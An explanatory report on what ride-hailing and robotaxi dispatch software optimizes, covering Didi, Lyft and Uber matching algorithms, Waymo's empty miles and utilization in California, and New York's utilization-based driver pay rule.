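# What Ride-Hailing and Robotaxi Fleets Optimize, and How the Public Could Check

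## How does a fleet run by software work, and who has a stake in it?

Ride-hailing is a taxi service that people order through a phone app. The company quotes a fare, picks a car and takes the payment, and software does nearly all of this without anyone looking at the individual trip. Uber and Lyft in the United States and Didi in China built the business on human drivers, most of whom supply their own cars. A robotaxi service looks much the same to the passenger, except that the car drives itself. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest one in the United States, and Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, is the largest in China.

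In both kinds of fleet, one company, the operator, controls which car goes to which passenger and at what price, whether or not it owns the cars. Its engineers must give the software a target, such as total fares, completed trips, short waits, profit, or a weighted mix of these. The objective is this target plus the limits the software must respect, such as no pickup more than fifteen minutes away. Operators rarely publish their objectives in full. Passengers see a price and the car's location on a map, and city councils see traffic, but it is hard to infer the target from either.

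### One ride, step by step

A rider in San Francisco opens the app at half past five on a weekday and types in an address four miles away.

The rider first gets a quote, which consists of a fare and an estimated wait. To produce it, the software estimates the length of the trip and compares the number of free cars nearby with the number of requests coming in. When there are more requests than free cars, many operators raise the fare in that area until the rush passes, which is called surge pricing. Riders see the quote before they agree to the trip, so it also affects who becomes a customer. The operator's count of trips leaves out anyone who sees a $31 fare and an eleven-minute wait and closes the app.

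If the rider accepts, the software decides which car to send, a step called dispatch. Sending the closest free car can be a mistake. That car may be the only one near a stadium that is about to empty, while another car is a minute from dropping someone off around the corner. The software can hold requests for a few seconds and match them to cars as a batch, or assign a car that has not finished its current trip. What the software should maximize is a mathematical question with several defensible answers.

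Then the software picks a route, within limits set by the car's abilities and by regulators. Waymo, for example, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and brought them back in late July. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and the company paused freeway rides in all its markets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Such a pause also affects riders who never use a freeway, because cross-town trips take longer on surface streets and leave fewer cars free for everyone else.

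After a drop-off, the software can leave the empty car where it is, send it to a parking spot, or move it to where demand is expected, which is called repositioning. All miles driven without a passenger, whether the car is cruising, repositioning or on its way to a pickup, are empty miles, also known in the trade as deadheading. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) examined the data that Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger service in the state. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. The average ride was 4.25 miles long, so the fleet drove roughly 3.9 empty miles for each ride. Hubbard suggests a few causes, including a fleet growing faster than demand and cars moving into new territory, but the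 filings aren't enough to determine which are responsible.

Utilization is the share of a fleet's working time or miles spent carrying passengers. Waymo's utilization by miles in California was about 52% that quarter. The two measures can differ. A car that parks for forty minutes between rides adds no empty miles, so its utilization falls by time but not by miles. An operator that keeps its cars moving toward the next likely request can have higher utilization by time but lower utilization by miles.

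The software also chooses when and where electric cars leave service to charge. A car that charges at four in the afternoon misses the start of the evening rush, but one that waits risks running low in the middle of it. Cars start out near the depot after charging, so nearby neighborhoods may get quicker pickups simply because of where the depot is.

The largest decision is where the fleet will operate. A robotaxi picks up and drops off only inside a mapped zone, its service area, which the operator draws, sometimes within an outer limit that a regulator has approved. In August the CPUC cleared Waymo to operate across 18 California counties, and Waymo said it would expand into them gradually. In October the company enlarged its zones in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a single week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*,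 2026). People who live inside a zone may still be unable to ride. In Dallas, the service was open from February to August only to people Waymo admitted from an interest list, nearly 150,000 of them, before it opened to everyone (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

### What changes when the driver goes

A human driver on a ride-hailing app can turn down a trip, wait where they like, or log off. The operator has to influence these choices with bonuses, higher pay in busy areas, and rules about how many trips a driver may refuse. How the fleet behaves therefore depends on the goals of thousands of drivers as well as the objective the engineers wrote into the software.

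A robotaxi operator decides where every car goes, even if that is the far edge of the service area at two in the morning. This makes the fleet easier to run, and it also makes it easier to tell who is responsible for poor service. When a ride-hailing company with human drivers serves a district badly, it can say, sometimes truthfully, that drivers avoid the place. A robotaxi operator can't blame drivers, though it can still cite low demand or roads its cars cannot handle.

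A driver paid by the trip absorbs most of the cost of waiting, in unpaid time, and of driving empty, in fuel. In a driverless fleet, both costs fall on whoever runs and owns the cars. They pay no wage while a car sits idle, but an expensive machine is earning nothing. The number of cars is also fixed on any given evening. Higher fares can bring out more human drivers, but they can't add robotaxis the company hasn't bought.

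Waymo still has remote staff who help cars that get stuck. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, about four for every hundred rides. The number of stops per mile driven held steady, so cars need as much human help per mile when empty as when carrying passengers.

It is also not always obvious who operates a fleet. Chinese robotaxi firms working abroad have largely supplied the driving technology and left the fleets to automakers, ride-hailing platforms and local companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). One firm may then build the driving technology, another own the car, and a third, whose objective is the one that matters to the rider, quote the fare and dispatch the car.

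### The size of the service in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, by the company's count in Popa's November report. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Sacra, an investor research firm, puts the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles, which fits with the 3,871 that Waymo listed in a software recall earlier in the year. These figures imply an average of around 18 trips per car per day, though some cars will be testing or in the depot at any time.

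California probably supplies around two-thirds of Waymo's rides. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, its busiest month in the state so far. In February, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Since then, the number of places it serves has more than doubled, while weekly rides have grown by about a quarter.

Waymo's US competitors include Tesla, which started a service in Austin in June 2025, and Amazon's Zoox, which opened one in Las Vegas that September. Both were much smaller than Waymo at the time. Uber offers other companies' autonomous cars through its own app. According to Yildirim (2026), in *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'*, these cars were available in seven cities in August, with as many as 15 planned by the end of the year, and Uber expects to commit over $10 billion to the effort.

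The Chinese operators are harder to compare because they publish different numbers. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, some outside mainland China, and that its cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometers, in California alone over the same three months. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not count the same kinds of driving, but it suggests that an operator can be in many cities and still run fairly thin service in each.

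Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its connected service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometers, nearly nine times the size of San Francisco. WeRide, a third Chinese company, had over 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

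### Who wants what

Riders want a short wait, a predictable fare, and a safe trip. For people whose medical conditions limit their driving, more than convenience is at stake. Waymo's Dallas announcement quotes the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas on what a driverless car offers them. Waymo chose the endorsement, but these riders' need is real.

Drivers want high earnings per hour and some control over their day. On an app that offers both human drivers and robotaxis, they also care how the software splits requests between the two, and the operator decides that split.

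The operator wants to grow first and make money eventually. Waymo is part of an Alphabet division that includes other businesses, and Hong reports that the division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. A company in that position may well accept empty cars and cheap rides in a new city for a while, then change its objective once the city depends on it.

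Other road users want fewer cars in their way and no dangerous driving. They include cyclists, bus passengers and the construction crews whose work zones Waymo's cars kept entering. They have no say in how cars are dispatched, even though an empty robotaxi takes up as much road as a full one.

Transit agencies would like robotaxis to bring people to stations, especially late at night or where buses are sparse. They have reason to worry that a fleet could instead take short trips on busy routes, leaving buses with fewer fares and more traffic.

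Other people get no service because they live outside the service area, cannot afford the fare or have no smartphone. Some of them would like the service to reach them, while others mainly want it not to slow their bus.

### Rain at rush hour

These wants conflict whenever cars are scarce. Suppose it is raining at a quarter to six, one car has just come free downtown, and three requests are open. The numbers are invented but not unusual.

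| Rider | Has waited | Drive to pickup | Length of ride | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker going a few blocks | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | $9 |
| Traveler going to the airport | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | $45 |
| Hospital cleaner going home | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | $16 |

If the software minimizes pickup time, it sends the car to the office worker, who could have walked. If it maximizes fare revenue, it sends the car to the traveler, who brings in $1.25 for each minute of the car's time, against about $1.13 for the office worker. But if the car then spends half an hour coming back empty, the airport trip brings in only about 68 cents a minute and the office worker is the better customer, so the choice depends on how far ahead the software plans. If the software serves whoever has waited longest, the cleaner gets a ride home. The car drives empty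 through heavy traffic for twenty minutes to reach the cleaner, which is bad for everyone else on the road, and in the time it takes to serve the cleaner it could have carried four people on short downtown trips.

Raising the price does not avoid the problem. If fares double, the office worker walks, the cleaner gives up and looks for a bus, and the traveler, who may be on expenses, pays $90. The queue disappears because rides now go to the people most able to pay.

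An operator can also sell priority. In June Waymo (2026) introduced Waymo Premier, an invitation-only membership that has a monthly fee and includes "prioritized matching". This has little effect on other riders in a quiet hour, but when rain raises demand, matching a member sooner makes someone else wait longer.

A human driver who could see all three requests would probably take the airport run. A robotaxi follows a rule, so the operator has to decide how to rank the requests before the rain starts, and any ranking favors someone.

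A fourth person may be standing in the same rain a mile outside the service area, and the software never receives that person's request. An operator that drew its zone tightly around downtown would shorten the average wait and probably raise its utilization, measured by either time or miles, because the people farther out would no longer be counted.

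## What do dispatch algorithms maximize?

Engineers at Didi, Lyft and Uber have each described how their software matches cars with riders. It scores every possible pairing of a free car with an open request, and every few seconds it picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. What the software maximizes therefore depends on what goes into the score.

Number the open requests *i* and the free cars *j*. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the score for sending car *j* to request *i*, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the software sends that car and 0 if it doesn't. The software solves:

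$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j} a_{ij}\le 1 \ \text{ for every request } i,\qquad \sum_{i} a_{ij}\le 1 \ \text{ for every car } j$$

The two limits mean that no rider gets two cars and no car gets two riders. (Shared rides need a longer formula.) This is called an assignment problem, and the Hungarian method, a procedure from 1955, solves it exactly with arithmetic that is easy by modern standards. The operator chooses how to score each pair of rider and car, and which pairs to score.

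### Short pickups or high fares

Sending each rider the nearest car can increase total pickup time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes Lyft's system, gives a small example. Driver A is three minutes from the first rider and driver B is two minutes away, so the software sends B. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is already taken, so A makes the ten-minute trip, and the two pickups take twelve minutes in total. If the software had waited and matched both riders together, it would have sent A to the first and B to the second, for a total of eight minutes.

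That is the case for collecting requests into batches. Didi came to batches from further back. Its first system broadcast each order to every driver within a set radius, and the first to accept got the trip. The company then moved to central matching with a score equal to minus the pickup distance. (Taken literally, the formula would then send no cars at all, since zero beats any negative total. A working version has to add a constant or insist on as many matches as possible.)

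A company that aims to earn money could score each pairing by its fare, but Didi didn't. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains why. When requests outnumber cars, a fare score ranks the requests by price and sends any available car to the top ones, however far it has to drive. Pickups get longer, and the software repeatedly passes over short trips. In the rain, the office worker's $9 ride would rank last every time the software ran.

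Scoring by pickup distance can backfire when few cars are free, because even the nearest one may be far away. It then spends so long reaching its rider that it serves fewer people, which leaves fewer cars free for everyone else. Economists call this spiral a wild goose chase. One remedy is to hold requests back or turn some down. Didi also drops any pair in which the car is beyond a set distance before it computes any scores, so a rider with no car within that distance is left out of that round.

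### What a car is worth somewhere else

Batching accounts only for the current cars and riders. But a trip also moves the car, and a car that ends up at a busy station is better placed than one at a quiet industrial estate. The main advance in the published systems is a way to quantify that difference.

The number is the value of a place and time, written *V*: the money an average driver who is free there can expect to earn afterwards. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who both log on in Oakland at seven in the morning. One earns $300 before stopping for the day and the other earns $150, so the value of Oakland at seven is $225. The score for a pairing then becomes:

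$$w_{ij} = r_i + \gamma^{\,t}\,V(\text{where and when the trip ends}) - V(\text{where the car is now})$$

Here *r* is the trip's reward, usually its fare, and *t* is the time until the drop-off, including the drive to the rider. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later money counts for less. A long pickup lowers the score because it delays everything after it, even without a separate rule against long pickups.

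The last term subtracts the same amount for every request a given car might take, but it matters when cars outnumber requests, because the software must then choose which cars to send. Say two cars are equally close to a rider, one near a stadium that is about to empty and the other on a quiet street. The fare and destination are the same for both, so the software sends the car on the quiet street, whose present location is worth less. Qin and colleagues also consider this fairer to drivers, because the trip goes to the one with poorer prospects.

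The software learns the values from completed trips through temporal-difference learning, a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates by acting and observing what follows. Suppose the software estimates the value of a car's present location at $40, and the car takes an $18 trip to a place worth $30. The total is $48 before discounting, or $8 more than expected, so the software raises its estimate for the starting point part of the way, perhaps to $40.80. When a car waits and earns nothing, the estimate falls. After millions of such corrections, the values form a map that changes by the hour. At night, Lyft's map of San Francisco shows high values only downtown, but on a weekday morning it shows them across a much larger part of the Bay Area. In one Chinese city, Didi's values were high in the suburbs before the morning rush, when many people there wanted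 a ride to the center, and high in the center before the evening rush.

The companies differ in how often they update the map. Didi's 2020 system learned from about a month of past trips and used the resulting map for days or weeks. Lyft updates its map continuously. Its engineers rejected deep neural networks because they found them too opaque for such a critical part of the business. Uber uses a deep network and retrains it weekly.

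Every version learns from past trips, at the fares people paid and under the dispatch rules then in force. A district with few requests or low fares gets a low value even if no engineer considered it, so trips ending there score lower.

### Two requests, one car

The following numbers are invented. One car is free, and two people want it.

| Request | Fare | What the car can expect to earn afterwards | Total |
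|---|---|---|---|
| A | $18 | $30 | $48 |
| B | $20 | $22 | $42 |

Software that compares only fares picks B, because $20 beats $18. Software that also counts expected later earnings picks A, by $48 to $42. If the car's present location is worth $40, subtracting that from each total leaves $8 for A and $2 for B, so the gap is still $6.

Now suppose that B is a trip home to a district the city wants served, and that a rule adds a bonus to the score of any trip there. The car goes to B only if the bonus exceeds $6. The bonus could be just a number the operator must add to the score, with no money paid out. The operator would then give up $6 of expected earnings each time the rule reversed a choice this close.

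The bonus needed also depends on the discount. If the software counts each future dollar as fifty cents, A is worth $33 and B $31, so a bonus of just over $2 is enough to make it choose B. If it counts each future dollar as less than 25 cents, it chooses B without a bonus. The same public bonus could therefore change the choice in one operator's system and have no effect in another's, because of a setting that riders don't see.

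The formula can also leave a rider with no car. If the car's present location were worth $45, A would score 3 and B would score −3. If only B's request were open, the total would be highest if the car waited for a better request. Azagirre and colleagues list rejecting a request as one of the platform's options, along with matching it or delaying the decision. An operator that wants to serve everyone it can has to add that goal to the score or the limits.

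### Whose income is the reward?

Didi and Lyft both describe their reward as drivers' income. For Didi, Qin and colleagues set two goals, the highest total income for drivers and the shortest average pickup distance. But a driver's income in that paper is a fixed percentage of the fare, the same for every order, so anything that raises drivers' total income raises total fares and the company's cut in the same proportion. The software would make the same choices if the reward were labeled "gross fares". For Lyft, Azagirre and colleagues define the reward as the driver's dollar earnings but use the trip fare in the formula that updates the values.

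The goal is also a total. It contains nothing about how the income divides among drivers, or about what a driver earns per hour.

Uber describes its reward differently. Its engineering post *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system that collects rewards "in the shape of utilization and throughput", meaning busy drivers and many trips. The post gives no unit for the reward, so a reader can't tell whether a $40 trip counts for four times as much as a $10 one, which would matter to someone who mostly takes $10 trips. Periods without a passenger earn a reward of zero, and including them lets the software assign lower values to what the engineers call dead-end locations.

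In each case the company chose the reward. Lyft's engineers write that Lyft can pick whatever scores best represent its objective. The clearest view of that choice comes from Didi's second paper, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*. Their score has separate dials:

$$w = p \times \big[\,c_1 \cdot \text{fare} + c_2 \cdot \text{change in location value} - c_3 \cdot \text{penalty}\,\big]$$

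The *p* in front is the estimated chance that neither the driver nor the passenger cancels. The penalty can cover whatever the business wants to discourage, such as long pickups or long waits. The software first converts all three quantities to a scale from 0 to 1, so the *c*'s are directly comparable. For the fare, it uses a rolling average of recent prices in the same area, because the engineers regarded temporary price changes and marketing discounts as noise.

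Didi set the weights in its dispatch algorithm by running thousands of past trips through a simulator and searching for the combination that did best on a goal the company chooses in advance, such as total driver income. The best weights differed sharply between two cities. In the first, the weight on the penalty for a long pickup rose from 0.002 at the start of the day to 0.004 at the end. In the second, where riders cancelled more often, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55, over a hundred times as high. The weight on the fare fell during the day in both cities, and in the first it dropped from 0.43 to 0.008 as the newly learned location values became more reliable. By evening, dispatch in the first city depended almost entirely on where the car would end up, and very little on the fare or the length of the pickup.

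Because of business constraints, Didi's live version also handled corner cases separately, including new drivers and riders who had already waited a very long time. The formula doesn't include these rules, but they may well be what gets the hospital cleaner from the rainy evening a car.

### What the companies found when they switched it on

Dispatch algorithms are hard to test because all riders draw on the same pool of drivers. If Lyft gave half its riders the new software and half the old, the new software would move drivers around the city and change the service for both halves. All three companies instead switch the entire system back and forth between the old and new software and compare the periods.

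Didi alternated between the old and new software every three hours and reversed the order each day. Lyft ran its test for a month in 2021 in every region it served. It randomly assigned blocks of time to the old or new software, swapped the assignments the following week so that each version ran on a Monday evening, for example, and discarded the data around each switch. The engineers found that a city took two or three hours to settle after a change, so they used blocks of more than four hours, which was unusually long for Lyft. Even so, some cars that the new software had placed well were still well placed when the old software took over, which means this kind of test tends to understate the benefit of looking ahead.

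Qin and colleagues report gains of 0.5% to 2% over software that minimized pickup distance, measured in total driver income, the share of requests that got a driver and the share of requests completed. They estimate that this could mean hundreds of thousands of extra orders a day at Didi's size.

Lyft reports that requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%. Most requests do find a driver, so the gain is much smaller as a share of all requests. If one request in ten had gone unmatched before, a 13% cut would mean 1.3 more matched riders per hundred, which is about what Didi got. Lyft also reports that rider cancellations fell by 3%, that the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%, and that the change brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue by its internal estimate. Azagirre and colleagues add that drivers had better earning opportunities, but they give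 no figure for driver earnings, which the algorithm maximizes.

In Uber's tests around the world, its dispatch method raised driver earnings by 0.52% and cut rider cancellations by 2.2%. Uber now uses the method in more than 400 cities.

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues published the most revealing results, because they broke them down by city. Their two-week test covered five cities, which they identify only by number.

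| City | Sample | Driver income | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (large) | 4.5 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II (large) | 6.1 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV (medium) | 1.0 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V (small) | 0.5 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI (small) | 0.2 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The average result was good, but the small cities did worse. They supplied only about 5% of the sample, so they barely affect the average. In City VI, drivers earned slightly more while a smaller share of riders completed their trips, and software built to maximize income could produce that result. The engineers suspect that looking ahead helps little where riders and cars are sparse. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and the changes in the smallest city could be partly due to chance.

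Didi then put the system into full service in one large city outside China in December 2021 and compared that city with 36 others nearby. It found an improvement of about 5.3% in an undisclosed mixture of company metrics, which it disguised for business reasons, so people outside Didi cannot tell what improved.

All of these results compare a company's new software with its own old software, on measures the company picked. None of them covers empty miles or differences in waiting times between neighborhoods. Didi's papers describe systems from around 2020 and 2022, Lyft's describes software it rolled out in 2021, and Uber's post gives a day and month but no year, though it cites the 2022 Didi paper. The companies may have changed the reward or the settings since. The basic design has spread between companies, and Zhiwei Qin is an author of both Didi papers and of Lyft's.

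### What robotaxi operators have disclosed

Uber says it also uses the same location values to match and reposition the autonomous vehicles on its platform, to place them where it expects "feasible demand" and get the most out of the fleet. Some demand isn't feasible because a robotaxi can't take every trip a human driver can. For example, an airport queue may be valuable to a human driver but worthless to a robotaxi whose service area excludes the airport road.

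Much less is public about how the robotaxi companies dispatch cars on their own apps. Waymo's filings with the CPUC cover results such as rides and empty miles, and its premium membership shows that it will move some riders up the queue for a fee, but neither reveals what its dispatch algorithm maximizes. On its help page for riders in Austin and Atlanta, Waymo says that the fleet "prioritizes ride requests that are close by" and that it can't guarantee a match. This is equally consistent with Didi's old rule of minimizing pickup distance and with a learned score, since a long pickup lowers that too. The page also describes Waymo's cars on Uber's app, before the service had opened in Atlanta, so it may not reflect how Waymo dispatches its far larger fleet in California.

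It is unclear whether Tesla, Zoox or Baidu has published anything comparable to the Didi and Lyft papers. Knowing the general method would not be enough to tell what a company maximizes, because the same formula works with different rewards. Without a driver to pay, an operator could use the whole fare as the reward, or the fare minus electricity and wear on the car. A company trying to grow could count completed trips regardless of fare. Each choice would send cars to different people.

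Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) points out that driverless service has spread into some of San Francisco's wealthiest neighborhoods but not to Oakland. It attributes this partly to technical limits and partly to "business decisions aimed at maximizing vehicle utilization". Uber competes with Waymo in San Francisco and argues in the same paper for networks like its own that mix drivers and robotaxis. Its explanation is a plausible guess, but it isn't evidence of what Waymo's engineers wrote into their dispatch algorithm.

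### When one company's car comes through another company's app

In Austin and Atlanta, riders can hail a Waymo only through Uber. *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* (Lung, 2024) reported that Uber would "exclusively manage and dispatch" the cars under a deal the companies announced that year. Uber also charges, cleans and maintains them, while Waymo handles the autonomous driving, according to Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city*. Uber is therefore the operator for dispatch, since its software assigns riders to the cars.

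Riders also have a small influence on which car they get. Someone who orders an UberX may be offered a Waymo in a pop-up and can accept it. Riders can raise their chances of getting one through a setting in the app, according to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*.

Under this arrangement, Uber's and Waymo's objectives conflict. If a Waymo is four minutes from a rider and a human driver is three minutes away, Uber loses nothing by sending the human, and its score may well favor doing so. Waymo loses the fare, and its car sits idle. This also annoys riders who specifically wanted a Waymo. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the experience "a little bit of a crapshoot" and said it was important for Waymo to have the relationship with the rider.

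The choice of what to maximize also affects drivers. When every car had a human driver, drivers' income and total fares rose and fell together, so it hardly mattered which one the software maximized. It matters once robotaxis join the app, because a trip that goes to a Waymo adds to total fares but not to any driver's income. Uber reports a 0.52% gain in driver earnings from tests of its ride-matching method, but those tests came before it applied the method to driverless cars, so the figure doesn't show what happens to drivers who share an app with them.

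Uber and a drivers' union disagree about whether robotaxis have lowered drivers' pay. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports a complaint by a union representing Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta. Uber's policy paper says earnings stayed consistent in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where drivers and robotaxis shared its app, but fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where drivers compete with separate driverless fleets. The paper also estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, most of whom work part time. Uber, which has an interest in the answer, has the data that could settle the question for Atlanta, including which requests its software gave to a Waymo while a driver waited nearby.

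Control over the cars is now moving back toward Waymo. In June Uber and Waymo ended their partnership in Phoenix, and Waymo returned the cars to its own fleet and app, according to Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026). In July Waymo gave notice that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber would then be free to bring in other robotaxi companies there, according to Popa's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). However, an Uber spokesperson said the new service would run "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

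If that holds, riders on the same Austin corner in 2028 could request a Waymo through either of two apps, each with its own score. The companies would have to agree on how many cars each app may send, or on which request gets priority when both apps try to send the same car. That private contract would affect who gets a ride as much as either company's algorithm.

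## What happens when a fleet aims for high utilization?

Utilization is one of the rewards that Uber's matching software learns from. High utilization appeals to drivers and owners because busy cars earn more, and to city officials because those cars are carrying passengers. Riders have the least reason to want it, because a car that can reach them in two minutes was usually sitting idle nearby, and a fleet with high utilization has few idle cars.

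### Four times the cars for half the wait

Suppose idle cars sit at random points across a city and the software sends the nearest one. Draw a circle around the rider and widen it until it takes in a car. A circle's area grows with the square of its radius, so if there are four times as many idle cars, a circle half as wide will do. The distance to the nearest car, and with it the pickup time, therefore falls with the square root of the density of idle cars:

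$$\text{pickup time} \approx \frac{1}{2\,v\,\sqrt{n/A}}$$

*n* is the number of idle cars, *A* is the area they cover and *v* is their speed. The formula uses straight-line distances. A street grid makes the drive about a quarter longer but doesn't change the square-root relationship. The formula is an approximation because real cars bunch together.

In a hypothetical 25-square-mile zone, cars average 10 miles an hour. Riders make 240 requests an hour, and each ride lasts 15 minutes, so 60 cars are carrying passengers at any moment. The operator can choose how many more cars to run.

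| Idle cars | Average pickup | Cars driving to a pickup | Whole fleet | Utilization by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 minutes | 6 | 166 | 36% |
| 25 | 3 minutes | 12 | 97 | 62% |
| 9 | 5 minutes | 20 | 89 | 67% |
| 4 | 7.5 minutes | 30 | 94 | 64% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 60 | 121 | 50% |

Cutting the number of idle cars from 100 to 25 makes each rider wait another minute and a half, which adds six hours of waiting across all riders every hour. It also shrinks the fleet by 69 cars, so it is probably a good trade. Cutting the number from 25 to 9 adds another eight hours of waiting every hour and shrinks the fleet by only eight cars, which is worth doing only if an hour of a car's time costs more than an hour of a rider's.

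Below about nine idle cars, utilization falls again, because the cars spend more extra time driving to riders than they save by not sitting idle. Dispatch engineers try to avoid this state, known as the wild goose chase. A fleet of 97 cars could also serve the same riders with only three cars idle, but pickups would then take about eight and a half minutes. A burst of requests can push the fleet from the state with shorter pickups toward this one.

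The trade-off between short pickups and high utilization is easier for larger fleets. If requests and idle cars both double, the average pickup drops from 3 minutes to 2.1 and utilization rises from 62% to 64%. A large operator can therefore beat a small one on both measures without better software.

### Waymo's empty miles

Robotaxis still drive many miles without passengers, although industry insiders had assured the transport writer David Zipper that empty driving would fall to very low levels (Streetsblog California, 2026). Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the monthly totals that Waymo files with the CPUC. From August 2023, when its full commercial service began in San Francisco, to December 2025, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips in California and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger aboard.

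The share was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and leveled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 over the whole period.

Waymo reports its empty miles in two parts. The share of miles spent driving to a confirmed pickup shrank slowly but steadily, as the square-root formula would predict for a growing fleet. The share spent repositioning or waiting for a request went up and down without any trend, while the number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month. Growth alone seems to shrink the pickup share, but the share spent repositioning or waiting depends more on what Waymo has its empty cars do.

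Rides also got longer in the second half of 2025, which Abdelhalim attributes to suburban expansion and the start of freeway service. The share of miles with a passenger hardly changed, so empty miles per trip must have grown roughly in proportion to ride length.

Hubbard examined later filings, for the third quarter of 2026, in which the share of miles with a passenger had fallen to 52.1%. Waymo drove about 16 million empty miles in California in those three months, compared with about 40 million in the 29 months that Abdelhalim studied.

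Operators claim confidentiality for much of what they file, and the public versions are heavily redacted. Abdelhalim had only statewide monthly totals, which count an empty mile on a bus route at rush hour the same as one beside a depot at four in the morning, though the first delays far more people. The totals also leave out riders' waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's empty miles shortened those waits.

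The filings do give some idea of how many requests failed. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, a tally of those filings, shows that Waymo received 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025 and fulfilled 95.5% of them. About 175,000 did not end in a completed ride, though riders may have cancelled some of these.

Streetsblog California's headline misstated Abdelhalim's result as a share of time. The study does report the time between one passenger's trip and the next, which had fallen to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. Waymo's utilization by time would be about 50% if a typical ride also lasted 18 minutes, and 40% if it lasted 12.

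Human drivers also cover many empty miles. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 study by Henao and colleagues that put the empty share above 40% for services like Uber and Lyft, similar to Waymo's share in late 2025. More recently, Uber and Lyft drivers in New York City had a passenger aboard for 68.5% of their miles between May 2023 and April 2024, according to the city Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025). They drove about 46 miles without a passenger for every 100 with one, compared with about 79 for Waymo in late 2025.

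New York's density probably explains part of the gap, and differences in which miles are counted may explain some of it too. The Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) counts only the miles that drivers cover while they are available on an app or working on a trip, so it excludes a driver's trip home with the app off. Waymo's count may well include its cars' trips back to the depot.

### New York divides by utilization

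New York has also tried to raise utilization by regulation. In 2018 the TLC commissioned two economists, Parrott and Reich, to review a minimum pay rule it had drafted. They argued in *An Earnings Standard for NYC's App-based Drivers* (2018) that the companies benefited from idle drivers and paid nothing for them. Uber and Lyft competed on short waits, generally five minutes or less, which required many idle cars, and the drivers bore the cost. Uber's and Lyft's drivers had a passenger about 58% of the time, compared with close to 70% at Via, a smaller company that specialized in shared rides.

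The TLC therefore put utilization into the pay formula. As the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2023) sets out, from February 2019 a company had to pay a driver at least this much for a standard trip:

$$\text{pay} = \frac{(\$0.631 \times \text{miles}) + (\$0.287 \times \text{minutes})}{\text{utilization by time}}$$

For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the numerator of the pay formula is $13.34. The TLC set the utilization rate at 58%, and dividing by that rate gave a minimum driver pay of $23.00. The division compensates drivers for the time they spend without a passenger. It also gave the companies a reason to keep drivers busy, because the TLC intended to update the rate, and the same trip would cost a company $26.69 at 50% but $20.53 at 65%. Parrott and Reich expected the companies to take on fewer new drivers, line up each driver's next ride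 before the current one ended, and promote shared rides.

The first year went fairly well. Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers in April 2019 and later began restricting access to their apps at slow times. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) compared June 2018 with June 2019. Average hourly pay before expenses rose from $28.27 to $30.75, and utilization rose by about 2%. The average wait fell from 5.82 minutes to 4.79.

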